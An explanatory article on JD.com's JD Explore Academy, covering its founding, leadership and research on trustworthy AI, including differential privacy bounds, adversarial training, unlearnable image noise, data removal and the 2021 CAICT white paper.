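# JD Explore Academy and its research on trustworthy AI

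## How the institute was founded and who ran it

JD Explore Academy (京东探索研究院) is a research institute of the Chinese online retailer JD.com. JD announced it in Beijing on 25 November 2020, and the computer scientist Dacheng Tao (陶大程) became its first director in March 2021. That year the academy made trustworthy AI one of its main research directions. The term refers to AI that engineers can build to be reliable, explainable, fair, accountable and protective of privacy, and can check for those properties. In July 2021 the academy published a white paper on the subject with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

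### Why a retailer wanted a research institute

JD buys goods from suppliers, sells them online and delivers them through its own warehouses and couriers. It also runs a marketplace for other sellers. In November 2026 its chief executive, Xu Ran, said JD had a workforce of more than 900,000, including nearly 700,000 front-line logistics workers, as the Jinan newspaper 济南时报 reported in *京东CEO许冉乌镇发言* (2026).

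A company like JD has obvious uses for software that forecasts demand or answers customers, but its interest in quantum computing and the theory of neural networks needs more explanation. JD's explanation starts with a 2017 speech in which its founder, Richard Liu, told staff that the company would concentrate on "technology, technology and technology" for the next twelve years. Later that year JD hired Bowen Zhou, until then chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group, to lead its AI work. By the end of 2020 more than 18,000 people worked in research and development at JD, according to *JD's Tech Future in the Eyes of Dr. Bowen Zhou*, an article on JD's corporate blog (Yang, 2021). JD spent nearly RMB 18 billion on research and development that year, or about 3% of the previous year's revenue.

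JD wanted to sell this technology as well as use it. For example, it built customer-service software that detects a shopper's emotions, then supplied it to the telecoms company China Unicom and a hospital in Sichuan, according to a profile of Zhou by Wang (2020), *Technology and Service Are in JD's Genes*. The profile also contains the first sign of the academy. Zhou divided JD's research into five areas, labelled A to E: AI, big data, cloud, devices and exploration. Wang wrote in March 2020, eight months before the launch, that Zhou would set up "an exploration research institute" under E where scientists from around the world could work with JD.

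Zhou later justified the academy to Yang on business grounds, saying that work at the frontier of information technology was the only certain way for a company to thrive over the next ten years, though plenty of retailers have done well without a basic-research laboratory. JD already had AI researchers, and Zhou's team had published over 130 papers by the time of Wang's profile, so the academy could add research with a longer horizon. JD was not entirely consistent about how long that horizon would be. In Yang's account, the academy would pursue "disruptive technologies from the basic theoretical level", while JD's announcements of Tao's appointment described AI applications that would drive the company's business.

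### The launch, and a conflict over its date

JD presented the academy at JDDiscovery, its annual technology conference, alongside four products for business customers. JD's own report of the day, *JD unveils four new enterprise level products*, lists the research fields as AI; quantum computing; data science, engineering and management; decentralized computing (computing spread over many machines with no central controller); scientific research ethics; and science and art. China Banking News left out engineering and management, and by May 2021 the list that Yang gave no longer included art. Every version includes ethics, but trustworthy AI was not a separate field at the launch.

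The academy aimed to recruit at least three leading international scientists in each field within three years, or at least eighteen by late 2023. According to China Banking News, Chinese state media presented it as an attempt to emulate the laboratories of large American companies: Bell Labs, where researchers developed the transistor; Google X, where the Waymo self-driving car began; and Amazon's Grand Challenge laboratory, which works on medical problems. The academy had no director until more than three months after it was announced.

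JD founded the academy in November 2020. Synced's *JD.com Set Up JD Exploration Research Institute to Further Research* dates the announcement to 25 November, as do China Banking News and JD's own conference report. Yang also wrote in May 2021 that Zhou had announced the academy "last November". JD's 2021 notice of Tao's appointment wrongly says the academy was set up "earlier this year". Perhaps the writer of the notice was counting from the start of actual work, but JD gave no such explanation.

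### What JD meant by trustworthy AI before the academy existed

In January 2020, ten months before the launch, Zhou was president of JD's cloud and AI business and chair of its technology committee. His article that month, *Trustworthy AI* (Zhou, 2020), named six dimensions of trustworthy AI. He described three of them, robustness, reproducibility and explainability, as "massive technical challenges". He wrote that the other three, fairness, value alignment and accountability, embody a company's social responsibility.

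A system is robust if it keeps working correctly when something disturbs its inputs or training data, such as a car-park camera that can still read a muddy number plate. Research is reproducible if another team can repeat it and get the same result. A system is explainable if people can find out why it produced a given output. For example, a customer who was refused a bank loan could learn that the reason was a short credit history.

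Fairness means that a system does not serve some groups worse than others without good reason. For example, a fair voice assistant understands speakers from Sichuan and Beijing equally well. Value alignment means that a system's behaviour fits the values of the people it affects. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation answers for what the system does.

Zhou tied these ideas to JD's products. He wrote that research on customer-service dialogue systems stressed fairness and value alignment, and that work on networks of connected cameras was making AI explainable and accountable, but he gave no measurements for either. He was relaxed about regulation, arguing that society can benefit from AI while it is still working out the rules. As an example, he said that Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 and people benefited from cars for over sixty years before the United States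 issued formal rules on seat belts. The same example could easily be used to argue for regulating sooner.

He also overstated the agreement on the six dimensions, claiming that the international community had already reached consensus on them. In August 2021 the think tank MacroPolo, in *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's*, found no widely agreed definition or framework, though it counted trustworthy AI among the more technical of the many initiatives on AI and society. JD's own list was not final either. It omits privacy, which became one of the academy's main subjects. A system protects privacy when it does not expose what it has learned about particular people. For example, a phone keyboard that has learned from millions of messages should never finish one user's sentence with another user's home address.

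Yang dates the six principles to 2019. Whatever their exact origin, they were still JD's stated position when the academy opened. Sina Technology's *京东周伯文谈AI挑战* (2020) reports that Zhou repeated all six at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 24 November 2020, the evening before the launch.

### Dacheng Tao and the trustworthy-AI group

JD announced Tao's appointment in the week of 8 to 12 March 2021, according to *This Week at JD (Mar. 8 – Mar. 12)* (2021). English-language sources call the post both "director" and "president".

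Tao came from academic machine learning, where he had long worked on computer vision and image processing. JD credited him at the time with more than 500 papers and nearly 60,000 citations. Much of this work concerns representation learning, in which a model learns which features of raw data matter. He received the IEEE Computer Society's McCluskey Technical Achievement Award for it in 2021. *Tao Dacheng*, his profile at The World Academy of Sciences, lists earlier prizes, including an Australian Eureka Prize in 2015 and a research award from the IEEE's data-mining conference in 2018, and his fellowship of the Australian Academy of Science.

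The same profile describes Tao as the academy's inaugural director and a senior vice-president of JD, and also as an adviser and chief scientist at the University of Sydney, which it gives as his affiliation. Tsinghua University's *Dacheng Tao* page lists him as a vice president rather than a senior one. Because he worked for both JD and the university, a paper with his name on it is not necessarily JD's work. Nearly all of the record that won him the job of director predates the academy. He has since left that post.

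Below Tao, the best evidence about the people working on trustworthy AI is an undated job notice, JD Explore Academy's *Research Scientist*. The group wanted scientists who could each lead a team in one or more of four areas:

- deep learning theory and explainability
- privacy preservation in machine learning
- AI ethics
- "AI + X"

The notice does not define the last of these, a phrase that usually means AI applied to another discipline. Robustness, one of Zhou's three technical challenges, is not listed separately.

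Applicants for the academy's jobs in Beijing needed a degree in mathematics, statistics, computer science, electronic engineering or a related subject, and at least two papers as leading author in top outlets such as the machine-learning conferences ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. They also needed either an excellent background in mathematics or statistics, or excellent programming skills. For the first, the academy preferred medallists from mathematics competitions. The second had to include Python and either PyTorch or TensorFlow, the two standard deep-learning toolkits. The criteria did not include training in law, philosophy or social science, although AI ethics was a quarter of the remit. The academy was evidently hiring people to prove theorems and run experiments, and it would approach ethics through that kind of work.

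Applicants were to write to Fengxiang He, at a JD address. He worked for the group and handled its recruitment, but the notice gives him no title, so it is unclear whether he led it. Fengxiang He's web page lists a degree in statistics from the University of Science and Technology of China and a doctorate in computer science from Sydney, Tao's university. His interests, which closely match the notice, are deep learning theory, explainability and privacy, with applications in economics. He has co-written papers with Tao. By October 2026 he was a lecturer in machine learning at the University of Edinburgh, according to its page *Fengxiang He* (2026).

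Several other JD units had similar names or interests, so their work is easily mistaken for the academy's. Zhou was founding dean of the JD AI Research Institute, a separate body listed in his career record on Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou* page. He left JD in November 2021. In 2020 he also headed the JD Technology Exploration Lab, according to the World Economic Forum's *Zhou Bowen* profile. A machine-learning team under Jinfeng Yi at the business unit JD Technology also researched trustworthy AI. Yi specialised in attacks on AI models and defences against them, according to *A Young Scientist Embracing Broader Future of AI* (Cao, 2021), so some of JD's expertise in robustness was outside the academy.

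### Three techniques behind the research

Three standard methods come up throughout the academy's research and its white paper. None of them originated at JD.

Adversarial training is a way to make a model more robust. It responds to the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. A few changed pixels, invisible to a person, can turn a correct label into a wrong one. The defence resembles a shop that trains its cashiers by slipping good forgeries into the till. For each training image, the computer searches among all sufficiently small alterations for the one that hurts the model most, then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, training looks for the model settings $\theta$ that solve

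$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input with correct label $y$, $f_\theta$ is the model, $\delta$ is the alteration, $r$ is its maximum allowed size, and $L$ measures the model's error. Training is slow because the computer has to repeat the inner search at every step. Accuracy on unaltered inputs often falls, and the model may still fail against kinds of alteration it was not trained on.

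Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an algorithm outputs. Suppose two datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ only in one person's record. A randomised algorithm $M$ satisfies the definition, with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$, if for every set $S$ of possible outputs

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less anyone can infer about that person from the output. For example, in a survey about shoplifting, each respondent tosses a coin in secret. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A shoplifter then says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest customer with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. A single "yes" doesn't prove that someone has shoplifted, but the total can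 still be used to estimate the approximate rate. If 30% of a large group say "yes", about 10% have shoplifted, since $0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.30$. The added noise makes the results less accurate or means more data is needed. In machine learning, programmers usually add the noise to the model's updates during training.

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting raw data in one place. For a phone keyboard, a central server sends the current model to many phones. Each phone improves its copy using the messages stored on it and returns only the changes. The server averages these changes, usually giving more weight to phones with more data, then sends out the new version, and the process repeats. The keyboard learns new slang while the messages stay on the phones. CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recommends wider use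 of both federated learning and differential privacy. The two work well together because federated learning alone doesn't guarantee privacy. An attacker who sees a phone's update can sometimes reconstruct part of the data behind it.

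## What the research on robustness, privacy, explainability and fairness found

Much of the research behind the academy's trustworthy-AI work began at the University of Sydney, where Tao and Fengxiang He were working in 2020. Two theoretical papers from that year list Sydney addresses and no JD address. The clearest result from the academy itself is a 2022 method for altering photographs so that AI models learn little from them. Four of the five authors listed JD Explore Academy as their address, and the fifth was at Tsinghua University. By 2026 other researchers had found several easy ways to get around the protection.

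### Using privacy to limit memorization

*Tighter Generalization Bounds for Iterative Differentially Private Learning Algorithms* links how well a model protects the privacy of the people in its training data to how well it performs on new data. He, Wang and Tao posted the paper in July 2020, four months before JD announced the academy.

They used a looser form of differential privacy with a second parameter, $\delta$. A randomised training algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record, and every set $B$ of possible models,

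$$\Pr[A(S)\in B]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in B]+\delta$$

For example, a bank might train a model with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.00001$. If there is a 20% chance that the model will refuse a certain loan when trained without Ms Li's record, adding her record can raise that chance to at most $e^{0.1}\times 0.2+0.00001$, or 22.1%. Because of $\delta$, an outcome that is impossible without her record may occur with it, but with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000.

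Such a model can't have memorized much about Ms Li, because it would have come out nearly the same without her. Its error on her record should therefore be close to its error on a stranger's. He and colleagues turned this idea into a generalization bound, a proved limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. If $\hat R$ is the training error and $R$ the expected error on new data, both between 0 and 1, then for a large enough training set

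$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat R-R|<9\varepsilon\,\big]\;>\;1-\frac{e^{-\varepsilon}\delta}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2}{\varepsilon}$$

The proof is by contradiction. It first shows that when a private algorithm receives many separate datasets and picks one, the gap on the chosen dataset is usually small. If some private algorithm violated the theorem, running it on enough datasets would probably produce a large gap on at least one. A private selection procedure could then pick out such a dataset, which would contradict the first step.

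The best earlier bound, by Kobbi Nissim and Uri Stemmer, had $13\varepsilon$ in place of $9\varepsilon$ and covered only two-way classification. The improvement has little practical use. The gap can never exceed 1, so the new bound rules nothing out unless $\varepsilon$ is below 1/9. The paper argues that the improvement matters because $\varepsilon$ had reached 10 in earlier deep-learning experiments, but at that level the bound falls from 130 to 90, both far above 1. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.00001$, the theorem limits the gap to 9 percentage points with a probability above 99%, but this requires about 286,000 training examples, compared with the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

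Training also takes many steps, and each one leaks a little more. If each of $T$ steps has the same privacy parameter $\varepsilon_0$, the whole run has a parameter of at most

$$\varepsilon'=\varepsilon_0\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\tilde\delta)}+T\varepsilon_0\tanh(\varepsilon_0/2)$$

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent and $\tilde\delta$ is a small extra probability of failure. For 10,000 steps at $\varepsilon_0=0.001$, simple addition gives 10. The formula gives about 0.48 when $\tilde\delta=0.00001$. Peter Kairouz and colleagues had already published this estimate. What He and colleagues tightened was the accumulated $\delta$, by about 0.05% in this example. And 0.48 is still far too large for the generalization bound to be informative.

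They applied the theory to a form of federated learning in which the server picks a random group of phones in each round. The server shrinks any unusually large update to a fixed maximum size and adds random noise to the average. The privacy guarantee covers a phone's whole contribution. It is stronger when the server picks a smaller share of the phones, since each phone then takes part less often, and weaker when there are more rounds. For $N$ phones and $T$ rounds, the limit on the generalization gap is proportional to $T/\sqrt N$, so with a million phones, ignoring constants, it is too loose to be informative after about a thousand rounds. Someone who sees only the shared model learns little about any one phone, but the server still receives each phone's update before the noise is added. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how much the noise would reduce accuracy.

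### What adversarial training costs

*Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (He, Fu and colleagues, December 2020) used the same theory to study robustness. It came out after JD announced the academy but three months before Tao's appointment.

He and colleagues argued that training on the worst alteration of each image, within some radius $\rho$, makes the model depend heavily on a few hard examples, so replacing one of them can change the model a lot. To measure the effect they defined "robustified intensity". At each training step, it compares the largest gradient (the size of the correction that one example demands) under adversarial and ordinary training:

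$$I_t=\frac{\max_{(x,y)}\big\|\nabla_\theta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\rho}L(f_\theta(x'),y)\big\|}{\max_{(x,y)}\big\|\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x),y)\big\|}$$

The intensity of each training step is the size of the largest correction in adversarial training divided by its size in ordinary training. Combining the steps gives a single intensity $I$ for the whole run. By the main theorem, the privacy parameter for adversarial training is $I$ times the one for ordinary training, apart from a very small term. If adversarial training triples the largest corrections, the limit on privacy loss also triples, and the limit on the generalization gap rises too.

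The theorem does not prove the trade-off the paper claims, because it gives only upper limits on leakage, and a higher limit does not mean that more information leaks. The theorem also treats the random variation between batches of training images as if it were deliberate privacy noise with a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell shape. Histograms of ten million samples each look Laplacian, but that resemblance cannot guarantee differential privacy, which has to hold for every possible output, including the rarest. The comparison also assumes equally strong noise in both kinds of training.

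The experiments are better evidence. He and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using two measures of the size of an alteration, and ran a membership inference attack, which guesses whether a given image was in the training set. In all four settings, as robustified intensity rose, the attack succeeded more often and the gap between training and test accuracy widened. The two findings are related because such attacks work best on models that do much better on their training images than on new ones.

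Training models to be robust also lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) trained models to resist changes of up to 4 steps on the 255-step scale of each colour value. Accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 94.66% to 89.51% on CIFAR-10, and from 76.27% to 64.50% on CIFAR-100.

### Making photographs unlearnable

Those figures come from the academy's own paper, which is mainly about data protection. Companies collect photographs from the internet to train models, including facial recognition systems, without asking the people in them. Fu and colleagues wanted to let people publish photographs that look normal but are nearly useless for training.

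They started from a method that Hanxun Huang and colleagues had introduced in 2021. Adversarial examples raise a model's error, and Huang's "error-minimizing" noise lowers it. For images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the computer solves

$$\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\rho_u}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

where $\rho_u$ keeps the noise $\delta_i$ too small to notice. It is like giving a student practice papers with the answers faintly pencilled in the margin. The student scores full marks in practice, learns nothing about the subject, and fails when the real paper has no pencil marks. A model trained on the altered images likewise learns to read the noise.

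Adversarial training breaks this protection because it looks for small changes to each image that raise the error again. The model can then reduce its error only by learning what is in the image.

Fu and colleagues put that search inside the design of the noise:

$$\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_i\;\min_{\|p_i\|\le\rho_u}\;\max_{\|a_i\|\le\rho_a}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+p_i+a_i),y_i\big)$$

The method generates protective noise $p_i$, finds the alteration $a_i$ that best undoes it, and adjusts the noise so that the error stays low despite the alteration. The protective radius $\rho_u$ must be larger than the alteration's radius $\rho_a$, because otherwise the alteration could subtract the noise.

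Routine changes such as cropping and flipping images during training destroyed the noise's protective effect, so the team optimized the noise over many random transformations of each image. For a model using adversarial training at radius 4/255 on protected CIFAR-10 images, this step lowered accuracy from 89.41% to 48.16%.

The table gives accuracy (%) on clean CIFAR-10 test images for a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, after training on a fully protected dataset. Random guessing would score 10%. Both kinds of noise change each colour value by at most 8/255, and the robust noise is designed to withstand adversarial changes of up to 4/255.

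| Radius of adversarial training | No protection | Error-minimizing noise | Robust noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66 | 13.20 | 27.09 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 28.21 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 30.69 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 35.80 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 48.16 |

The repair clearly worked against the attack it was built for, but it gave weaker protection against ordinary training. It also gave little protection against a different classifier, DenseNet-121, which reached 81.48% accuracy on protected images with adversarial training at 4/255, compared with 83.27% on clean ones. None of the three test datasets was for face recognition, although facial recognition was one of the motivations for the work.

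Protecting only part of a dataset gave mixed results. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 images had robust noise, adversarial training at 4/255 reached 88.09% accuracy, compared with 79.41% from the clean 20% alone, so the model had evidently learned from the protected images. At 2/255, the protected images did not improve accuracy, which was 82.98% with them and 83.37% without.

### Whether the protection still works

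The academy's noise no longer works against a developer who takes simple precautions. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it against seven countermeasures on CIFAR-10. Without countermeasures, a ResNet-18 reached 25.81% accuracy, close to the original result. JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploaded photographs, raised accuracy to 80.99%, and ECLIPSE, which cleans images with a diffusion model, raised it to 82.05%. Training on clean data gives between 80% and 90%.

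Later versions had the same weakness. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes a successor called stable error-minimizing noise, which uses random transformations to strengthen the protection. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it held the model's accuracy to 32.43% under adversarial training, but JPEG compression brought accuracy back up to 81.58%.

The 2022 experiments trained every model from scratch, but developers commonly start from a model that has already learned from millions of other images. They may then not need a countermeasure, because a model that can already recognise a cat has little need for the added noise. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned such pretrained models on protected CIFAR-10 images. With the academy's noise, a ResNet-50 reached 85.06% accuracy, against 86.48% on clean data, and a ResNet-18 reached 74.46%, against 84.10%.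 DenseNet-121 reached only 61.05%, against 87.17%, so the outcome depends heavily on the model. When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers of a ResNet-18 with random ones, a few at a time, its resistance to unlearnable data steadily disappeared.

Protecting only part of a training set is also still a problem. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) argues that existing methods work only when the entire training set is unlearnable, which is a little too sweeping given the 2022 result at radius 2/255. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports weaker protection when only some images carry noise. How much this matters depends on what the data's owner wants. Someone protecting their own photographs may be satisfied if a model learns nothing from them, even if it learns a lot from other people's, but a company that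 wants to make its whole dataset useless has to protect nearly all of it.

Low test accuracy may also overstate how well data is protected. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 works on keeping data out of models or removing it afterwards, and ran experiments on images and text. They found that small changes to a model's weights often restored the supposedly missing knowledge.

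Newer kinds of noise protect images better. Wang and colleagues' method kept accuracy below 60% against each of the seven countermeasures, although colour normalization followed by JPEG compression raised a ResNet-18's accuracy to 67.97%. Li and colleagues' method cut a pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%. But as Fu and colleagues had already pointed out, people who protect their images this way cannot change them after publication, so the protection also has to withstand countermeasures invented later.

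### Deleting what a model has learned

People may want the effect of their data removed from a model that has already been trained on it. Retraining from scratch without the data would work, but it takes a lot of computation. *Knowledge Removal in Sampling-based Bayesian Inference* (Fu, He and Tao, 2022) proposed a shortcut. Only part of the credit for this paper belongs to the academy, because Fengxiang He listed both JD and Sydney as affiliations, while Fu and Tao listed only Sydney. The idea also predates Tao's appointment, since *Bayesian Inference Forgetting*, a preprint from January 2021, defines successful removal in nearly the same way.

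The method removes the influence of unwanted data from Bayesian models that keep many plausible settings of their weights, drawn by random sampling, instead of a single best one. It estimates how far the unwanted data pulled the weights and shifts every sample back by that amount. This is much faster than retraining, but it moves the whole collection of samples without changing its shape, so it cannot exactly reproduce a retrained model, as the paper acknowledges.

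On CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues' method fell well short of retraining. They used it to remove 3,000 images of one class from a small network. The original model misclassified 18.91% of those images and a retrained model misclassified 46.69%. Their method reached 31.14%, less than half of the way from the original to the retrained model. A membership inference attack still identified 69% of the deleted images as training data, compared with 80% before deletion and 52% after retraining. The paper's own estimate of the distance from a retrained model fell by only 0.2%. A company could hardly rely on this method to prove that it had honoured a deletion request.

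In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found similar problems when they tested several ways of removing data from models, including one from the same family, which estimates the data's influence. When they tried to restore the deleted knowledge, most of the models behaved very differently from a model retrained without the data.

### Explainability and fairness

For Zhou, explainable AI meant that people could trace the reasons for an output, whereas Tao's group mostly meant explaining why deep learning works at all. The JD Explore Academy job notice lists "deep learning theory and explainability" as a single research area. Tao spoke about why deep learning works at a Chinese Academy of Sciences forum in September 2021, according to the announcement in 图与推荐's *直播* (2021).

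Large neural networks often do well on new data, even though they can have far more adjustable weights than training examples and can memorize even randomly assigned labels. Older theories explain little about very large networks because their measures of capacity usually grow with network size. The bounds from 2020 avoid any explicit dependence on size, and He and colleagues presented their theory as a contribution to explainability, transparency and accountability.

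But the theory explains less than this suggests. The July 2020 bound is informative only when training is very private, and most successful networks have no such privacy guarantee. The December paper is an attempt to close this gap, but its weakest assumption is that ordinary batch noise can be treated as privacy noise. Neither result would help a customer find out why a bank's model refused a loan, because that requires a method for tracing one decision back to its causes, and none of these papers provides one.

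There is even less evidence on fairness. The group's list of research areas doesn't name it, though the heading "AI ethics" could include it. None of the papers on privacy, robustness or data removal compares how well a model serves different groups of people. The most common test dataset in these papers, CIFAR-10, could not have shown such a difference because its ten classes are all animals and vehicles.

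## The 2021 white paper and its plan for putting principles into practice

The white paper that the academy wrote with CAICT gives prominence to fairness and to explaining decisions to individual customers, two subjects on which the academy's own research offers little. Digital Policy Alert's *Published White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* dates the white paper to 9 July 2021. CAICT released the paper during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to the China Daily report *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (He Wei, 2021).

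Both of these accounts name only CAICT, not the academy. The entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *White Paper on Trustworthy AI* (2025), instead lists the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology as the responsible organisation and classes the paper as non-binding. But CAICT often represents the ministry's position, as MacroPolo pointed out, so the paper was a reasonable guide to what regulators might ask for later.

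In the preface, CAICT and JD Explore Academy explain that governments had already agreed on principles, such as those the G20 proposed in June 2019, and that the urgent task was to turn them into technologies, products and applications. They also quote Xi Jinping, who in October 2018 told the Politburo to ensure that AI was secure, reliable and controllable. Their plan has four layers: five characteristics of trustworthy AI, four technologies that support them, what a single company should do, and what an industry should do together.

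### Five characteristics, and one that is missing

The five characteristics closely match the five risks that He Wei lists from the white paper. CAICT has kept using the framework. In March 2023, Wang Yuntao of CAICT presented a version of it in the slides *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (Wang, 2023), which also include tests for AI systems. The table lines up the three lists.

| Characteristic | Risk | Test |
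|---|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | Insecure algorithms | Security and robustness tests |
| Transparent and explainable | Opaque models | Explainability assessment |
| Data protection | Privacy leaks | Review of how the company collects, uses and stores data |
| Clear responsibility | Disputes over who is liable | Check that decisions can be traced |
| Diversity and inclusiveness | Biased decisions | Fairness test |

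CAICT and the academy drew the characteristics from a count of what 84 documents on AI ethics had in common, which Wang Yuntao attributes to the survey *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*. They also drew on a pledge by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body. The draft pledge called for an "inclusive and shared, fair and orderly" environment for developing AI (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2019).

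Counting documents is a sensible way to find principles that most people will accept, but it can't show whether those principles are enough. It also tends to drop ideas that few documents mention, which may be why value alignment, one of the six dimensions Zhou named for JD in 2020, is not among the five.

"Controllable" covers part of the gap, since people can stop a system that is doing harm. But a shop's recommender could have all five characteristics and still work against its users by repeatedly offering expensive instalment loans to people who are already in debt. It could resist every attack, explain its offers ("you looked at a loan yesterday"), protect its data, log each decision and treat all shoppers alike.

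### The academy's hand in the text

The academy's influence is clearest in the white paper's four supporting technologies, which cover stability (the translation's word for robustness), explainability, privacy protection and fairness. Tao named the same four at the Shanghai conference, and Wang Yuntao credits him with calling them the "four rulers" for judging trustworthiness. The white paper's preface, however, lists only stability, explainability and fairness as the core issues.

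Tao told He Wei that the first task was to find ways to quantify algorithms, models and systems on all four properties. Tao's definitions, as Wang Yuntao reports them, give little help with this. Stability is defined as the ability to resist malicious attacks. An engineer can measure that for a given attack, but the definition leaves out accidents such as a muddy number plate. Fairness means that AI "treats all users fairly", which is circular.

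Reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a shop has 1,000 urban and 1,000 rural customers, and 500 of the urban customers and 200 of the rural ones would use a coupon. If the shop gives coupons to 30% of each group, starting with the likely users, it reaches 60% of the likely urban users and all of the likely rural users. If it instead gives coupons to 60% of the likely users in each group and to nobody else, 30% of urban customers get one but only 12% of rural customers do. Somebody has to choose between the two measures before an engineer can test whether the system is fair.

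The academy's influence also shows in the references, which include papers by Fengxiang He and by Tao's co-authors. The white paper mistakenly cites one of these, He and colleagues' July 2020 preprint on generalization bounds, to support a claim that federated learning may weaken privacy. The preprint describes federated learning as a promising answer to the privacy problem and analyses a version that adds noise for further protection.

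The preprint applies its formula for accumulated privacy loss to federated learning. If 1% of phones take part in each round and each noisy update has a privacy parameter of 1, the parameter for the whole run is about 3.2 after 1,000 rounds and 6.9 after 4,000, again with $\tilde\delta=0.00001$. He and colleagues also apply the formula to a method that trains on data held in one place, so privacy loss builds up with repeated training whether or not the data stays on phones. They never compare the privacy of the two approaches, and the formulas alone can't show which is more private, because the federated guarantee covers a phone's whole contribution while the other covers a single record.

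A conference version, *Tighter Generalization Bounds for Iterative Privacy-Preserving Algorithms* by He, Wang and Tao, came out at the end of July 2021, too late for the white paper. It tightened the main bound from $9\varepsilon$ to $4\varepsilon$ for $\varepsilon$ up to 1/5, and He and Tao listed both the academy and Sydney as affiliations. It also added experiments that attacked image classifiers throughout training to find out which images the models had learned from. The attacks revealed more the longer a model trained. These were ordinary classifiers, so the result again concerns training in general.

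The white paper's warning is still sound, but the paper should have cited research on attacks that reconstruct data from phones' updates. The error is surprising because He and Tao, who wrote the cited preprint, both worked at the academy.

### A recommender from design to operation

The third layer of the plan covers what a company does. It includes company culture and management, but most of the detail concerns the life of an AI system, which the framework divides into planning and design, research and testing, and operation. Wang Yuntao uses a shop's product recommender as one example. When a shopper opens the app, the system collects and stores data on their behaviour, narrows millions of items to a few hundred in stages, and returns a list.

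At the design stage, the company assesses the risks in its data, decides who will be responsible for harm, and sets out users' rights. It also plans for security and fairness, and makes sure that a person can take over from the system. For example, if a recommender starts promoting a recalled heater, staff could switch every shopper to a plain list of bestsellers.

The four technologies matter most during research and testing. Engineers gather a broad sample of data, so that the recommender works for shoppers in small towns as well as big cities, and they keep records of how they trained it. They might use differential privacy to limit what it learns about any one shopper. They also defend it against attacks. A seller might pay for thousands of fake orders to push a product up the list, so a good test would include a burst of them. Wang's own example of an attack is from face recognition,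 where the company RealAI reportedly unlocked 19 phones with specially designed glasses.

Once the recommender is running, the company monitors it, tells shoppers that AI is choosing what they see, explains what the system is for, and provides ways to complain and claim compensation. Staff need to be able to intervene, for instance by lowering the weight of some items or breaking up clusters of similar ones.

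Wang pays most attention to what Chinese writers call the information cocoon, in which a shopper who once bought a tent sees little except camping equipment. Few people report that they dislike a recommendation, so the system also treats a shopper's failure to click on a recently seen item as a sign of disinterest. To widen the choice, it adds products from categories related to the shopper's recent clicks, and seasonal goods such as fruit that is about to come to market. Wang cites unnamed "corporate research" for these measures, and the slides have no figures on whether shoppers then saw a wider range of products.

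The example also shows a conflict in the framework between accountability and data protection. For accountability, the company should log what each user did and what the system recommended, so that a reviewer can later work out why a shopper saw a particular product. But these logs record people's private interests in detail, which is a reason to keep less data. Wang recommends encrypting stored data and sorting it into classes, which reduces the risk of a leak. The company still has to decide how long to keep the logs and who may read them.

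### Standards, outside tests and insurance

The fourth layer consists of shared standards, third-party assessment, and insurance, because a company that checks its own recommender has an interest in passing it.

Assessment began before the white paper came out. CAICT and JD Explore Academy report that the AIIA assessed 16 AI systems from 11 companies in 2020. This was a small start relative to the alliance's size. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, counted 511 companies among the 567 members on its published list.

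The AIIA is independent of any single developer, but less so of the industry and the state. Four government bodies, including the industry ministry and the internet regulator, led its founding in October 2017. Luong and Arnold found that state-owned enterprises and government members made up nearly half of its vice-chairs. The alliance also runs competitions whose winners can receive subsidies, and it has argued that platforms like itself should lead the standardization of AI chips. A buyer could reasonably trust the alliance to catch a weak face-recognition system, but it seems less likely to fail a product that the government badly wanted to succeed.

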